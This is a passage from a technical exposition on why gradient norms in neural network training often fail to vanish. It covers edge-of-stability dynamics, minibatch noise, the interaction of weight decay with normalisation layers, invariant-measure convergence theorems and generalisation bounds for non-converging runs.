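Zhang and colleagues found the same pattern in Transformer-XL, a language model that can draw on earlier segments of a text. They trained it on WikiText-103, a collection of Wikipedia articles, using the original developers' code but four attention layers instead of six. One run lowered the learning rate smoothly from 0.00025, and three others kept it constant at 0.00005, 0.0001 or 0.00025. They estimated the gradient from about 900,000 tokens and reported that it failed to vanish even more clearly than on ImageNet.

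### Explanations that the experiments tested

Zhang and colleagues checked whether the steps had been too large or the runs too short by training ResNet-101 for 90 epochs at each of three constant learning rates, 0.1, 0.01 and 0.001. The gradient norm did not go to zero in any run, and it was larger at smaller learning rates. This is the opposite of what would follow from the standard theorem if the smoothness constant L and the gradient noise variance s² stayed the same, because the theorem's error floor, Lηs², shrinks with the learning rate η. In these runs, however, both the sharpness and the noise were larger at smaller learning rates.

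The loss was still falling at the end of some of these runs, so Zhang and colleagues extended the run with learning rate 0.01 to 300 epochs. It made no clear progress after about epoch 50, and the gradient norm did not decrease. This is good evidence that the run was not too short, at least at that learning rate. A much smaller learning rate and a much longer run might still reach a stationary point. Theory supports that choice, but few people have enough compute for it.

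Kinks in the loss could also keep the gradient large, as they do for |x|. ResNet-101 uses ReLU, but Zhang and colleagues rejected this explanation because they considered Transformer-XL differentiable. Their argument is weak because the official Transformer-XL code also uses ReLU, in the layers between its attention layers. GPT-2 provides better evidence because it uses the smooth function GELU. When Tran and colleagues trained a version with 124 million weights, its gradient norm hardly decreased while the loss kept improving. The gradient can therefore stay large without kinks, though kinks may contribute in networks that have them.

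Finally, sampling error does not appear to fully explain the large gradient. A sample's gradient is the full-batch gradient plus random error, which makes its norm larger on average. Zhang and colleagues measured the gradient norm at the same weights with larger and larger samples. The estimate fell from 2.68 with a few hundred images to 0.70 with about 164,000, but the last three values were 0.72, 0.71 and 0.70, so it was levelling off well above zero.

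### Where the gradient does vanish

Zhang and colleagues also trained a ResNet on CIFAR-10, which has 50,000 small training images in ten classes. They trained for 200 epochs with a learning rate of 0.1, divided by ten at epochs 100 and 150. Here both the training loss and the gradient norm fell to nearly zero. They expected the gradient norm to fall with the loss, because the cross-entropy loss limits the size of the gradient.

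If a network's weights stay bounded, a loss near zero forces every per-example gradient towards zero. Let p be the probability that the network gives to the correct class of one example, so that the loss on that example is −log p. The gradient of this loss with respect to the logits has a length of at most √2 · (1 − p), which is at most √2 times the loss because 1 − p is never larger than −log p. The gradient with respect to the weights is at most this length times the sensitivity of the logits to the weights, and that sensitivity is bounded when the weights are. An example with a loss of 0.01 therefore has a gradient of at most about 0.014 times that sensitivity.

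A network that fits its training data perfectly therefore gets close to a stationary point almost automatically. ResNet-101 did not fit ImageNet perfectly, so its per-example gradients stayed large. It could have reached a stationary point only if those gradients cancelled exactly, which is a much more delicate condition.

Defazio (2025), in *Why Gradients Rapidly Increase Near the End of Training*, pointed out that researchers long tested optimisers on MNIST and CIFAR-10, where there is little label noise and minibatch gradients often shrink to nearly zero. In language modelling, the label is the next word, and the same context can have several reasonable continuations, so label noise prevents a perfect fit.

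Suppose that word A follows a context 60% of the time and word B follows it 40% of the time. The best a model with one weight can do is give A a probability of 0.6. At that point, each occurrence of A has a gradient of −0.4 and each occurrence of B has a gradient of 0.6. The average over all the data is 0.6 × (−0.4) + 0.4 × 0.6 = 0, so the model is at a stationary point. But the gradient of a minibatch of 24 occurrences typically has a magnitude of about 0.1, because the minibatch rarely contains A and B in exactly the right proportions.

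The number of passes over the data matters because a large network trained on the same examples many times can memorise the particular answers, including the noise. The CIFAR-10 run made 200 passes. Language models often make a single pass, so they can rarely memorise answers this way.

These factors don't explain every result. Tran and colleagues measured the gradient norm in four settings, using the full dataset for images and a batch of 100,000 for text:

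| Network and data | Gradient norm during training |
|---|---|
| ResNet-18 on CIFAR-10 | Fell |
| ResNet-18 on ImageNet | Rose |
| BERT on C4 | Fell with AdamW |
| GPT-2 on the Pile | Hardly fell |

BERT is a language model that learns to fill in missing words, and C4 and the Pile are large text collections. Neither BERT nor GPT-2 finished one pass over its training data, and both were trained to predict words that the context doesn't fully determine. Yet the gradient norm fell for BERT and hardly fell for GPT-2. A falling norm is also weaker evidence of reaching a stationary point than a norm that reaches zero.

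Weights can also keep moving without random minibatches. In *Dynamical stability and chaos in artificial neural network trajectories along training*, Danovski, Soriano and Lacasa (2024) trained an 83-weight network to classify iris flowers, using the full-batch gradient at every step. They found hints of both regular and chaotic paths of the weights, depending on the learning rate. This shows that a large learning rate can be enough to keep weights moving, but the network is too small to show whether it is the main cause in large networks.

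### Why training logs overstate the gradient

Most training software records the length of the minibatch gradient, because it is available at every step for free. This number is often much larger than the gradient norm that convergence theorems describe. Let v be the average squared distance between a per-example gradient and the full-batch gradient. For a minibatch of B examples with gradient g_B,

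average of ‖g_B‖² = ‖∇f(θ)‖² + v/B.

At a stationary point the first term is zero, but the second is not unless the network fits every example perfectly.

With gradients from two batch sizes, one can solve for both unknowns. Aach, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *OpenGNS*, used this method, which goes back to work from 2018:

‖∇f(θ)‖² ≈ (B_big · ‖g_big‖² − B_small · ‖g_small‖²) / (B_big − B_small).

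In the ImageNet estimates above, the largest sample gave a gradient norm of 0.70, and the smallest, about 1/500 the size, gave 2.68. Applied to these estimates, the formula gives a squared gradient norm of about 0.48, or a norm of 0.69. Sampling error therefore explains almost none of the 0.70, but it made the norm from the smallest sample nearly four times too large.

The gradient noise scale, S = v/‖∇f(θ)‖², is the batch size at which noise contributes as much to the minibatch gradient's squared length as the full-batch gradient does. At batch size B, the typical minibatch gradient norm is √(1 + S/B) times the full-batch norm. Aach and colleagues measured S in 433 training runs and found values in the hundreds of images for image generators, up to tens of thousands of images for classifiers, and up to about a million tokens for GPT-style language models. When S is a million tokens, the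 minibatch norm is about 2.2 times the full-batch norm for a batch of 256,000 tokens and about 5.6 times for a batch of 32,768 tokens.

The noise scale can change with the learning rate. In one comparison with the same model, data and batch size, Aach and colleagues found that it varied nearly tenfold when they raised the learning rate by factors of 8 and 16. A correction worked out for one run may therefore be badly wrong for another.

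The logged gradient norm can also stay nearly flat while the true gradient norm falls. If the noise term v/B stays at 0.27 while the true norm falls from 0.3 to 0.03, the logged norm falls only from 0.60 to 0.52. If the noise grows as the true norm falls, the logged norm can rise.

There is some evidence that the noise does grow in language models. *Why Does Adaptive Batching Help LLM Pretraining?* (2026) measured the gradient noise in models with 100 million to 1 billion weights after moving the weights away from their starting values in random directions, by 50 preset distances. The distance was a useful predictor of how much the noise grew. The experiment involved no training, though, and training moves weights in directions that are far from random.

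### Large language models since 2025

Recent training logs look much like the flat curves of 2021. In *Supernova* (2025), the loss of a language model fell from 11.2 to 2.14 while its average gradient norm stayed between 0.5 and 0.7. The gradient norm of *Manacá-1B* (2026), a Brazilian Portuguese model, was near 0.10 for most of training, apart from a few spikes, the largest reaching 24.5. Each spike came with a brief jump in the loss.

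*Does the Mixer Matter?* (2026) has the most complete record. It reports the gradient norm at all 366,211 steps of each of 32 training runs of tiny bilingual models. After the warm-up phase, in which the learning rate rises to its full value, the norm was above 1 on at least 98.7% of steps in every run, and the median norms for groups of runs were between 2.6 and 3.6. Norms can also increase during training. When Defazio trained a model with 120 million weights on 200 billion tokens, the norm more than doubled towards the end.

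These numbers shouldn't be compared with one another, because the models differ in size, batch size and weight scale. They agree with what Zhang and colleagues found, but they don't show that the full-batch gradient stays large. Logs like these record minibatch gradients, which are noisy and would look similar even if the full-batch gradient were shrinking.

Measurements that separate the two are rarer. *Critical Batch Size Revisited* (2025) applied the two-batch formula to saved versions of OLMo, an open language model, with 1 billion and 7 billion weights. It compared batches of 1 and 64 and averaged over 4,096 batches of text that the models had not seen. It aimed to find efficient batch sizes, and the efficient batch size for the smaller model grew during training. This would be expected if noise increasingly outweighed the gradient, but it does not show whether the noise rose, the gradient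 fell, or both.

The evidence that the full-batch gradient stays large in language models therefore comes mainly from Transformer-XL and the 124-million-weight GPT-2, both small by current standards. Researchers could now test larger models with modest resources. Aach and colleagues published the estimated squared gradient norm separately from the noise for 178 runs of GPT-style models with up to 1 billion weights. Donaghy, Wilcox and colleagues (2026), in *OPEN-1B*, released the full pretraining data of a 1.6-billion-weight model and a saved version from every 100th step. Anyone with enough computing power can use the data and saved versions to estimate the gradient over a very large sample at any stage of the run.

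### Runs that stop while the loss is still falling

The ImageNet result concerned runs whose loss had settled. Many language-model runs end earlier, when the planned data or computing time runs out. The validation loss of *Manacá-1B*, measured on text kept out of training, was 2.07 and still falling when the schedule ended. Such a network may be far from a stationary point simply because training is unfinished. More steps could fix that, whereas they made little difference in the 300-epoch ImageNet run.

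A common way to describe such runs is to fit a curve to the loss after T steps:

loss(T) = E + A/T^α.

Here E is the fixed value that the loss would approach with endless training, not an average as in the earlier proof. A sets how far above E the loss starts, and α sets how fast the excess loss, A/T^α, shrinks. Doubling the number of steps multiplies the excess by 2^(−α). This factor is about 0.71 when α = 0.5, which means about 29% of the remaining excess is removed.

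With E = 2, A = 100 and α = 0.5, the loss is 3.0 after 10,000 steps, 2.71 after 20,000 and 2.5 after 40,000. Over the next 1,000 steps it falls by only about 0.006, which is easy to miss on a noisy plot. The run looks finished, but the loss is still about 0.5 above its floor and would not come within 0.1 of it until step one million.

Exponents in practice are often smaller than 0.5. *Neural Scaling Universality* (2026) gives 0.14 to 0.19 for earlier models, 0.28 for Chinchilla (a study of how to divide a training budget between model size and data), and about 1/3 for later language-model training. These exponents describe how the loss falls as the amount of data grows, which is proportional to the number of steps when training makes a single pass with a fixed batch size.

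| α | Excess loss removed by doubling the steps | Steps needed to halve the excess |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 29% | 4 times as many |
| 1/3 | 21% | 8 times as many |
| 0.28 | 18% | 12 times as many |
| 0.15 | 10% | About 100 times as many |

The fit has to be treated with care, especially the floor. *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026), a textbook-style account of deep learning theory, calls such a law a local empirical model, not a universal theorem. Some fits have no floor. For example, *Training Dynamics Underlying Language Model Scaling Laws* (2025) describes the loss after an early slowdown as a pure power of T, which amounts to setting E = 0.

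The choice matters more over longer ranges. A pure power law that matches the example above at 10,000 and 20,000 steps has an exponent of about 0.15. At 40,000 steps it predicts a loss of 2.44, compared with 2.5 in the example, a gap that ordinary noise could hide. At a million steps it predicts about 1.5, compared with 2.1. A short run therefore can't show how much further the loss can fall, even if the curve fits it well.

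The learning-rate schedule can also make a run look converged when it isn't. *The Holistic Storage of Verb+Up Phrases in Text-based and Audio-based Language Models* (2026) trained three models for 20 epochs on BabyLM, a small text collection. The final gradient norms were 0.16, 0.44 and 0.38, and the learning rate had decayed to zero, which the paper considered consistent with full convergence. But the norms were not close to zero, and a learning rate of zero stops the weights whatever the gradient. Better evidence would be a loss that stays level when training continues at a learning rate large enough to move the weights.

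## Why the loss settles while the gradient does not

Judged by its slope alone, the ImageNet loss should have fallen to about zero within an epoch, and curvature can explain why it levelled off instead. Let g be the gradient that a step uses and H the Hessian. If the loss is quadratic along the step, then

f(θ − ηg) − f(θ) = −η⟨∇f(θ), g⟩ + (η²/2) gᵀHg.

The first term is the decrease that the slope predicts. The second is the loss that the step regains because the slope changes along the way. A minibatch gradient is correct on average, so the first term averages −η‖∇f(θ)‖². Once the loss stops changing on average, the two terms cancel:

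average of ‖∇f(θ)‖² = (η/2) × average of gᵀHg.

The loss settles when the decrease from following the gradient balances the increase from curvature. Both can shrink to zero, which takes the weights to a stationary point, or both can stay large. For a gradient norm of 0.7 to persist, the average of gᵀHg, where g is the minibatch gradient and H is the Hessian of the loss, must be about 10 at a learning rate of 0.1 and about 1,000 at 0.001. It can get that large in neural networks because the steps are too large for the curvature, because weight decay shrinks layers whose scale does not affect the output, and because minibatches add noise.

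### Steps too large for the curvature

On the parabola f(x) = (h/2)x², the gradient is hx, so each step of gradient descent multiplies x by 1 − ηh. With a learning rate of 0.01, the result depends on whether the curvature h is below 200:

| Curvature h | Multiplier | What x does |
|---|---|---|
| 50 | 0.5 | Shrinks smoothly |
| 150 | −0.5 | Changes sign at every step and shrinks |
| 200 | −1 | Changes sign at every step and keeps its size |
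| 250 | −1.5 | Changes sign at every step and grows |

Gradient descent with learning rate η on a parabola with curvature h is stable only if h is below 2/η. A quadratic loss with many weights behaves like a separate parabola along each direction of curvature, so a run can diverge because the curvature in just one direction is above 2/η.

Neural networks cross this threshold routinely. Cohen, Kaur and colleagues (2021), in *Gradient Descent on Neural Networks Typically Occurs at the Edge of Stability*, trained a small network on 5,000 CIFAR-10 images with the full-batch gradient and a learning rate of 0.01. The sharpness, or largest curvature, rose steadily until it reached the threshold of 200. The weights then began to swing back and forth along the sharpest direction, and the swings grew for about 215 steps, until the loss spiked. On a parabola the run would have diverged, but here the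 loss began falling again, with many small rises on the way, while the sharpness stayed at or just above 200. Cohen, Kaur and colleagues named this regime the edge of stability.

A small enough learning rate avoids the edge of stability but slows training. When a VGG image classifier was trained with nearly infinitesimal steps, its sharpness rose from 6.3 to a peak of 2,227.6, so an ordinary run would need a learning rate below about 0.0009 to stay stable throughout. In one comparison on the small network, training took 3,700 steps at a stable learning rate and 1,000 at a larger one.

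Nobody has fully explained why the sharpness rises. It rises less in wide or shallow networks and on easy tasks. *A Journey to the Edge of Stability* (2026) concludes that it rises only if it starts below the level at which it would stabilise and the effective learning rate allows the increase.

### Why the run does not blow up

Cohen, Damian and colleagues (2024), in *Understanding Optimization in Deep Learning with Central Flows*, explain the recovery with an argument that Damian and others introduced in 2023. Suppose the weights swing around a central point θ̄ along the sharpest direction u, and let x be their current displacement. Let h now stand for the sharpness, which varies with the weights. The gradient at the displaced weights is approximately

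∇f(θ̄ + xu) ≈ ∇f(θ̄) + xh·u + (x²/2)∇h.

The middle term drives the swings, but it changes sign with x, so it averages out over time. The last term contains x², which is never negative, so it always points towards higher sharpness, and a step against the gradient lowers the sharpness. Larger swings therefore lower the sharpness more. Once the sharpness falls below 2/η, the swings shrink, the sharpness rises again and the cycle repeats.

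A function of two weights reproduces this balance exactly:

f(x, y) = ½yx² − 0.00005y.

Here y is the curvature in the x direction, and the second term lowers the loss as y grows. With a learning rate of 0.01, the run can alternate between x = 0.01 and x = −0.01 while y stays at 200. The gradient in x is yx = ±2, and the gradient in y is ½x² − 0.00005 = 0. The loss is the same at every step, but the gradient norm is 2. At the midpoint, x = 0, the gradient norm is only 0.00005.

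Cohen, Damian and colleagues used this reasoning to derive a smooth curve, which they call the central flow, that follows the averaged path of the weights. Let q be the average squared distance between the actual weights and this curve. Then

average loss ≈ loss on the curve + q/η,

average squared gradient norm ≈ squared gradient norm on the curve + 4q/η².

Swings that add e to the loss therefore add 4e/η to the squared gradient norm. If they add only 0.001 to the loss and the gradient on the curve is negligible, the gradient norm is larger at smaller learning rates: 0.2 at a learning rate of 0.1, 0.63 at 0.01 and 2 at 0.001.

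Measurements on a vision transformer, an image classifier built from attention layers, matched both formulas closely. The squared gradient norm was much smaller on the curve than at the actual weights. Cohen, Damian and colleagues describe the loss on the curve as a hidden measure of progress because it always falls, even while the measured loss goes up and down. The derivation is informal and covers only full-batch training. Its predictions become less accurate at large learning rates and, on some problems, with cross-entropy loss.

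The gradient on the curve need not be zero either. The curve follows the negative gradient, minus any component that would raise the sharpness above 2/η. It can therefore stop at a point where every downhill direction would raise the sharpness past that limit. Similarly, minimising x² subject to x ≥ 1 stops at x = 1, where the gradient is 2.

Lowell (2022), in *There is a Singularity in the Loss Landscape*, tested which part of the gradient reduces the loss. For networks trained on the ten classes of CIFAR-10 with full-batch gradient descent, Lowell split the gradient into its component along the nine sharpest directions and the remainder. The sharp component made up most of the gradient and grew as the learning rate shrank, while the remainder stayed roughly constant. Lowell then took one step along each component separately and recomputed the loss. For a VGG network at a learning rate of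 0.001, the step along the sharp component raised the loss by 0.0208 on average, and the step along the remainder lowered it by 0.0072.

The split was less clear at the smallest learning rate, 0.0001. There the sharp component of an AlexNet, another image classifier, lowered the loss by 0.0012 on average, more than the remainder did, though individual steps varied by several times that amount. The growth of the sharp component could still explain why Zhang and colleagues found larger gradients at smaller learning rates.

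Three papers from 2026 refine the theory but don't contradict this account. *The Multiple Timescales of Gradient Descent on the Edge of Stability* notes that the usual shortcut of letting the learning rate go to zero can't describe the edge, because the sharpness then always stays below 2/η, and it derives the central flow more carefully. *Edge Flow* adds an equation for the size of the swings to reproduce how the sharpness overshoots 2/η and then settles, whereas the central flow holds it at the threshold. For two-layer linear networks, *The Origin of Edge of Stability* finds that the alternating cycle emerges gradually as the learning rate passes the threshold.

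### A function whose minima are all too sharp

The feedback works only if flatter regions lie nearby. Zhang and colleagues ran gradient descent on a function that has none:

f(a, b) = 100 sin(a) sin(b).

Its minima, such as a = π/2 and b = −π/2, all have curvature 100 in every direction, so the stability limit there is a learning rate of 2/100 = 0.02. At a learning rate of 0.01, the multiplier near a minimum is 1 − 0.01 × 100 = 0, and the run converged to a stationary point very quickly.

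At 0.04 the multiplier is −3. If b is at its best value and a starts 0.01 away from its own, the first few displacements of a are −0.03, 0.09, −0.27, 0.80, −2.06 and 1.47. The growth stops because the sine function flattens and turns back, which limits how far each step can go. From this starting point, a stays within about 2.56 of the minimum but doesn't settle at it.

Zhang and colleagues ran 2,000 steps at this learning rate and found that in the last 500 the weights kept jumping among a few points. The loss and the gradient norm oscillated, but their averages over time converged. The average gradient norm can't be zero in such a run, because the weights move only when the gradient is nonzero.

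*Understanding the unstable convergence of gradient descent* proves that if every stationary point in a region has either a direction of negative curvature or a sharpness above 2/η, gradient descent from almost any starting point does not converge to any of them. The theorem assumes continuous second derivatives and rules out some degenerate cases, such as a curvature of exactly 1/η at a stationary point. Every stationary point of the sine function meets the curvature condition at a learning rate of 0.04, because each has a curvature of −100 or 100 and the threshold 2/η is 50.

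The theorem does not explain why a run stays bounded. For networks, the paper gives some evidence that the activation functions matter. A network with two hidden layers, trained on 5,000 CIFAR-10 images at a learning rate of 2/30, converged with ReLU or tanh but diverged without activation functions.

### Weight decay in layers whose scale does not matter

Normalisation layers can remove stationary points altogether. Let w be the weights of a layer whose output goes through normalisation, and suppose that the loss on the data, D, satisfies D(cw) = D(w) for every c > 0, whatever the other weights are. Differentiating with respect to c at c = 1 gives

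⟨∇D(w), w⟩ = 0.

The data gradient is thus perpendicular to the weights w. Weight decay adds the penalty (λ/2)‖w‖², whose gradient λw is parallel to the weights, so the data gradient cannot cancel it. The inner product of the total gradient with w is λ‖w‖², so the total gradient's norm is at least λ‖w‖, which is positive unless w = 0.

This proof, from *Understanding the unstable convergence of gradient descent*, requires exact invariance for each training example. Normalisation layers usually add a tiny constant to the number they divide by, which breaks the invariance slightly. Stationary points can then exist, but only where the signal entering the normalisation is about as small as that constant. The sharpness there is of the order of one divided by the constant. If the constant is 0.00001, the sharpness is about 100,000, far too high for gradient descent to settle there at any ordinary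 learning rate.

This result alone doesn't explain a large gradient. With λ = 0.0001 and weights of length 10, the lower bound λ‖w‖ is only 0.001. The result also allows approximate stationary points. If we add weight decay to the earlier loss b²/(a² + b²), the data gradient at (a, 0) is zero and the total gradient is only λa, which becomes smaller as decay shrinks a.

As weight decay shrinks a, the curvature in the b direction, about 2/a², grows. At a learning rate of 0.1 it reaches 2/η = 20 when a is about 0.32, and any small deviation in b then starts to grow. Because the data gradient is at right angles to the weights, its steps also lengthen the weight vector. Weight decay can bring a normalised layer to the edge of stability even if nothing else does.

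#### The balance between decay and gradient steps

The two effects on the length of w can cancel. One step of SGD replaces w with (1 − ηλ)w − ηg, where g is the data gradient on the minibatch. Since g is at right angles to w, Pythagoras's theorem gives the new squared length:

(1 − ηλ)²‖w‖² + η²‖g‖².

The length stays constant when this equals ‖w‖². Expanding the square and dropping the tiny term η²λ² leaves 2ηλ‖w‖² = η²‖g‖², and so

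‖g‖/‖w‖ = √(2λ/η).

With λ = 0.0001, cutting the learning rate from 0.1 to 0.001 raises the equilibrium ratio ‖g‖/‖w‖ tenfold, from 0.045 to 0.45. At equilibrium, each step turns the weight vector by an angle of about η‖g‖/‖w‖ = √(2ηλ). At a learning rate of 0.1, this is 0.0045 radians, or about a quarter of a degree, and it doesn't shrink however long training continues.

A layer takes time to reach the balance. If the layer is scale-invariant and its gradient norm doesn't depend on the direction of the weights, that norm is proportional to 1/‖w‖, and the gap closes over roughly 1/(4ηλ) steps. That is 25,000 steps at a learning rate of 0.1 and 2.5 million at 0.001, so a short run at a low learning rate may end before the layer reaches the balance.

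Defazio checked the ratio by training ResNet-50, an image classifier, on ImageNet for 100 epochs with λ = 0.0001 and a constant learning rate of 0.1. The ratio of gradient norm to weight norm started at a different value in each normalised layer, but in all of them it quickly reached the predicted value and stayed there for the rest of the run.

### Gradients that rise late in training

Most training schedules lower the learning rate towards zero, which makes the predicted ratio √(2λ/η) rise without limit. In Defazio's ResNet-50 runs with a falling learning rate, the measured ratios closely matched the prediction for most of training. Near the end, both rose rapidly, but the measured ratios rose more slowly because the smaller steps could no longer change the weights fast enough.

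The same rise appeared in Defazio's language model with 120 million weights, whose gradient norm more than doubled late in training while its weight norm fell rapidly. The run used AdamW with a smoothly falling learning rate and took about 780,000 steps, each on 256,000 tokens of educational web text. A run one-twentieth as long, a common length for comparing optimisers, was too short to show the rise.

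To correct this, Defazio multiplied the weight decay at each step by the current learning rate divided by its maximum, η/η_max. The falling learning rate then cancels out of the formula, and the equilibrium ratio stays at √(2λ/η_max). In the language model, this version of Adam, called AdamC, removed most of the rise in the gradient norm, kept the weight norm far steadier and gave notably lower loss. Defazio tuned the learning rate separately for each method, so the improvement doesn't come from a poorly chosen learning rate for AdamW.

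The theory fits this experiment only approximately. The argument for Adam leaves out momentum and measures length in a way that depends on the optimiser's scaling. Transformers also don't have a normalisation step directly after every layer, so Defazio applied the correction to every linear layer except the last. On ResNet-50, the corrected version of SGD removed the sharp rise at the end, but a slow upward drift over the whole run remained unexplained.

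The late fall in weight norm doesn't seem to depend on a particular optimiser. *Correction of Decoupled Weight Decay* (2025) reproduced it in a simple simulated system. The weight norm settled at about 0.71 at a constant learning rate, as the formula predicted, but dropped towards the end when the learning rate fell smoothly to zero.

The size of the rise varies between recipes. *ScheduleFree+* (2026) reports that after the warm-up, the gradient norm changed by only 25% with AdamW and stayed almost constant with AdamC. With Schedule-Free Learning, which averages the weights instead of lowering the learning rate, the norm more than doubled at a weight decay of 0.05 but was steadier at 0.002. A falling learning rate is therefore not the only possible cause of the rise. In all these cases the weights shrink, which raises the gradient in a normalised layer even if the layer's output stays the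 same.

The shrinkage still affects training, because each step turns a shorter w through a larger angle, as a higher learning rate would. Correcting the weight decay can therefore change the loss as well as the gradient norm. In such a run, a rising gradient norm is a poor guide to whether the model is getting closer to a good solution or further from one.

### Minibatch noise at a fixed learning rate

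Noise alone can keep SGD away from a stationary point, as the error floor of the standard theorem suggests. On the parabola (h/2)x² with gradient noise of variance s², the average squared gradient settles at

ηhs²/(2 − ηh).

With small steps, the mean squared gradient norm is close to ηhs²/2, so if sharpness h and noise s stay fixed, dividing the learning rate η by 100 divides the typical gradient norm by about 10. In the constant-rate ImageNet runs, the gradient norm instead grew as the learning rate shrank. Sharpness and noise also grew, which can offset the smaller η in the balance equation.

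Andreyev and Beneventano (*Edge of Stochastic Stability*, 2024) distinguish this noise-driven wobbling from oscillation caused by excessive curvature. They derive the balance equation given at the start of this section for both cases, so a run that satisfies it could be in either. To tell them apart, they raise the learning rate or shrink the batch partway through training. Swings caused by noise get somewhat larger and settle again, whereas excessive curvature throws the weights out of the valley and the loss spikes.

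The sharpness of the full-batch loss does not reliably predict which of these will happen. Consider two examples whose losses are 150x² and 5x², with curvatures of 300 and 10. Their average has curvature 155, so full-batch gradient descent with a learning rate of 0.01 multiplies x by −0.55 at each step and is stable. SGD on one example at a time multiplies x by −2 or 0.9, depending on which example it draws. Over many steps, the magnitude of x grows without limit because the doublings outweigh the small reductions.

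Andreyev and Beneventano therefore defined batch sharpness, which measures the curvature of each minibatch's own loss along that minibatch's gradient:

batch sharpness = average of (g_Bᵀ H_B g_B) / average of ‖g_B‖².

g_B and H_B are the gradient and Hessian of the loss on minibatch B. In the two-example case, batch sharpness is about 300, above the threshold of 200. In networks trained on subsets of CIFAR-10 and on SVHN, a set of photographed house numbers, batch sharpness rose to about 2/η and stayed there, whatever the batch size. Full-batch sharpness levelled off at a lower value, and smaller batches made that value lower still. Raising the learning rate or shrinking the batch caused a spike only if batch sharpness had already reached 2/η, but noise-driven wobbling was present during most of training.

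Minibatch training thus seems to have its own edge of stability. *Momentum Further Constrains Sharpness at the Edge of Stochastic Stability* (2026) extends the finding to SGD with momentum, where the edge's location depends strongly on the batch size. These experiments used much smaller tasks than ImageNet, where Zhang and colleagues' estimates of sharpness varied too much to test the idea. The edge is a likely cause of the large ImageNet gradients, but no one has measured how much of the gradient it accounts for.

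### The invariant-measure theorem

Zhang and colleagues wanted a notion of convergence that doesn't depend on which mechanism keeps the weights moving. They picked one of the first n weight settings in a run uniformly at random and asked how the loss changes when SGD takes one more step from there. They proved that, with high probability, the expected change is at most of order 1/√n. As the run gets longer, the average change in the loss per step therefore goes to zero, whether or not the gradient does.

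The proof has two parts:

1. Weight decay keeps the weights bounded. The theorem assumes that each layer starts within a certain size limit w. Up to that limit, the gradient step can add at most ηλw to a layer's size, and decay takes off the fraction ηλ of it. The layer never crosses the limit, so the loss never exceeds some number M.

2. Adding up the changes in the loss over n steps leaves only the difference between the last value and the first. The average actual change is therefore at most M/n. The expected change at a given step differs from the actual one because of the random choice of minibatch, but over n steps these differences average out at a rate of 1/√n.

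The theorem doesn't assume a smooth loss, a limit on the noise or a perfect fit to the data, but its assumption about the starting weights is very restrictive. For a ReLU network with more than two layers and inputs of length at most 1, it forces the length of the output to stay below λ. With λ = 0.0001, the network would assign practically the same probability to every class throughout training, so it could not learn anything useful. Zhang and colleagues acknowledge that the assumption may fail in practice.

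A second version of the theorem covers networks with batch normalisation under a much milder assumption. It requires only that the scale parameter of a normalised final layer starts below 2√m/λ, where m is the batch size. For m = 256 and λ = 0.0001, that threshold is 320,000. However, the theorem's upper bound on the loss is very loose, about 10 million for the same values. The result therefore supports the claim that the average change eventually vanishes, but gives no useful estimate of when.

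Neither version implies that training works well. The second part of the proof doesn't rely on the steps following a gradient, so it applies to any procedure that keeps the loss bounded, even one that moves at random. The theorem doesn't show that the loss reaches any particular value or establish anything specific about the final weights.

The average loss need not approach a limit either. A loss could be 0 for one step, 1 for the next 10, 0 for the next 100 and so on, with each block ten times as long as the last. Its average change per step would go to zero because it changes so rarely, but its running average would keep moving between about 0.09 and 0.91. Zhang and colleagues cite a construction by Jean-Christophe Yoccoz in which a continuous rule on a bounded region produces time averages with no limit. They leave open whether gradient descent on a neural network can do the same.

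They can prove a weaker result for any continuous update on a closed and bounded set. Along a suitably chosen sequence of steps in the run, the distribution of the weights visited so far approaches an invariant measure. A different sequence of steps could lead to a different invariant measure, just as a different starting point can.

### Why a lower learning rate still reduces the loss

If the weights were exactly at a stationary point, changing the learning rate would do nothing, because the full-batch step would be zero at any rate. In practice, lowering the rate often makes a stalled loss fall again, as it did in the ImageNet run. The balance equation explains why. Suppose the loss has settled at learning rate η, and let G be the average squared gradient norm. Now take one step with a learning rate of rη, where r is between 0 and 1. The slope term shrinks by a factor of r, but the curvature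 term shrinks by r². The expected change in the loss is therefore

−rηG + r²ηG = −r(1 − r)ηG,

which is negative whenever G is not zero. With η = 0.1, a gradient norm of 0.7 and a tenfold cut, the first step lowers the loss by about 0.0044 on average.

This calculation assumes a quadratic loss, but Zhang and colleagues proved a version for general losses with continuous second derivatives. If the weights stay in a closed and bounded region and follow an invariant measure on which the gradient is not zero everywhere, some sufficiently small learning rate lowers the expected loss. The theorem doesn't specify how small the rate has to be, and it covers only the first step after the cut. In later steps, the weights leave the old distribution and the curvature can increase.

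Cohen, Kaur and colleagues trained a network at a learning rate of 2/200 until it reached the edge of stability, and after 6,000 steps cut the rate to 2/300. The sharpness, which had stayed at about 200, immediately began to rise and stopped at about 300, the new threshold. A cut can thus lower the loss in two stages. The smaller steps first damp the swings across the valley, which removes the extra loss q/η. The weights can then move into sharper regions that the larger steps had kept them out of, until they reach the new edge of stability and start to swing again.

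## The argument that stationarity does not matter

The measurements and mechanisms above suggest an argument against the standard theory:

1. Many neural networks never come close to a stationary point.
2. These networks perform well.
3. Therefore a network can perform well without reaching a stationary point.
4. Therefore a proof that a training method converges to stationary points is a poor guide to how good the method is.

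The first statement holds for several carefully measured networks, such as the ResNet-101 trained on ImageNet, and fails for others, such as the ResNet that fitted CIFAR-10 almost perfectly. This is enough to establish the third statement, because one network that performs well with a large gradient shows that a small gradient isn't necessary. It doesn't show that a small gradient would make no difference, since the same network might do better or worse if it reached a stationary point. The second statement depends on what "perform well" means, and the fourth doesn't follow from the third.

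### What counts as good performance

Users want a low loss on new data. One classical approach is to show that replacing a single training example barely changes the final model's loss on any example. The model's loss on new data should then be close to its training loss. A run that never settles has no final model to which this argument could apply.

*On the generalization of learning algorithms that do not converge* therefore uses the average loss on an example over an endless run. Let β be the most that this average can change, on any example, when one of the n training examples is replaced. If M is the largest possible loss, then with probability at least 1 − δ,

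average loss on new data ≤ average training loss + β + 2(nβ + M) · √(ln(2/δ)/(2n)).

With 50,000 examples, M = 1 and δ = 0.05, a β of 1/50,000 limits the gap between the two losses to about 0.024. If β is 1/√50,000, or about 0.0045, the limit is 2.7, which is useless because the loss never exceeds 1. The theorem requires the averages to exist and to be the same from almost every starting point, but it doesn't require the weights to settle or the gradient to shrink.

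The paper tested the idea on CIFAR-10 with a constant learning rate of 0.01. Four VGG16 runs moved through different regions of weight space, but their test accuracies settled into the same range. Further runs used training sets with random errors in up to half of the labels. With more errors, the time-averaged test loss depended more on the particular training set, and the test error rose. This fits the theory, but label errors could have caused both changes separately. The experiments also give only a lower estimate of β, so they can't show how tight the bound is.

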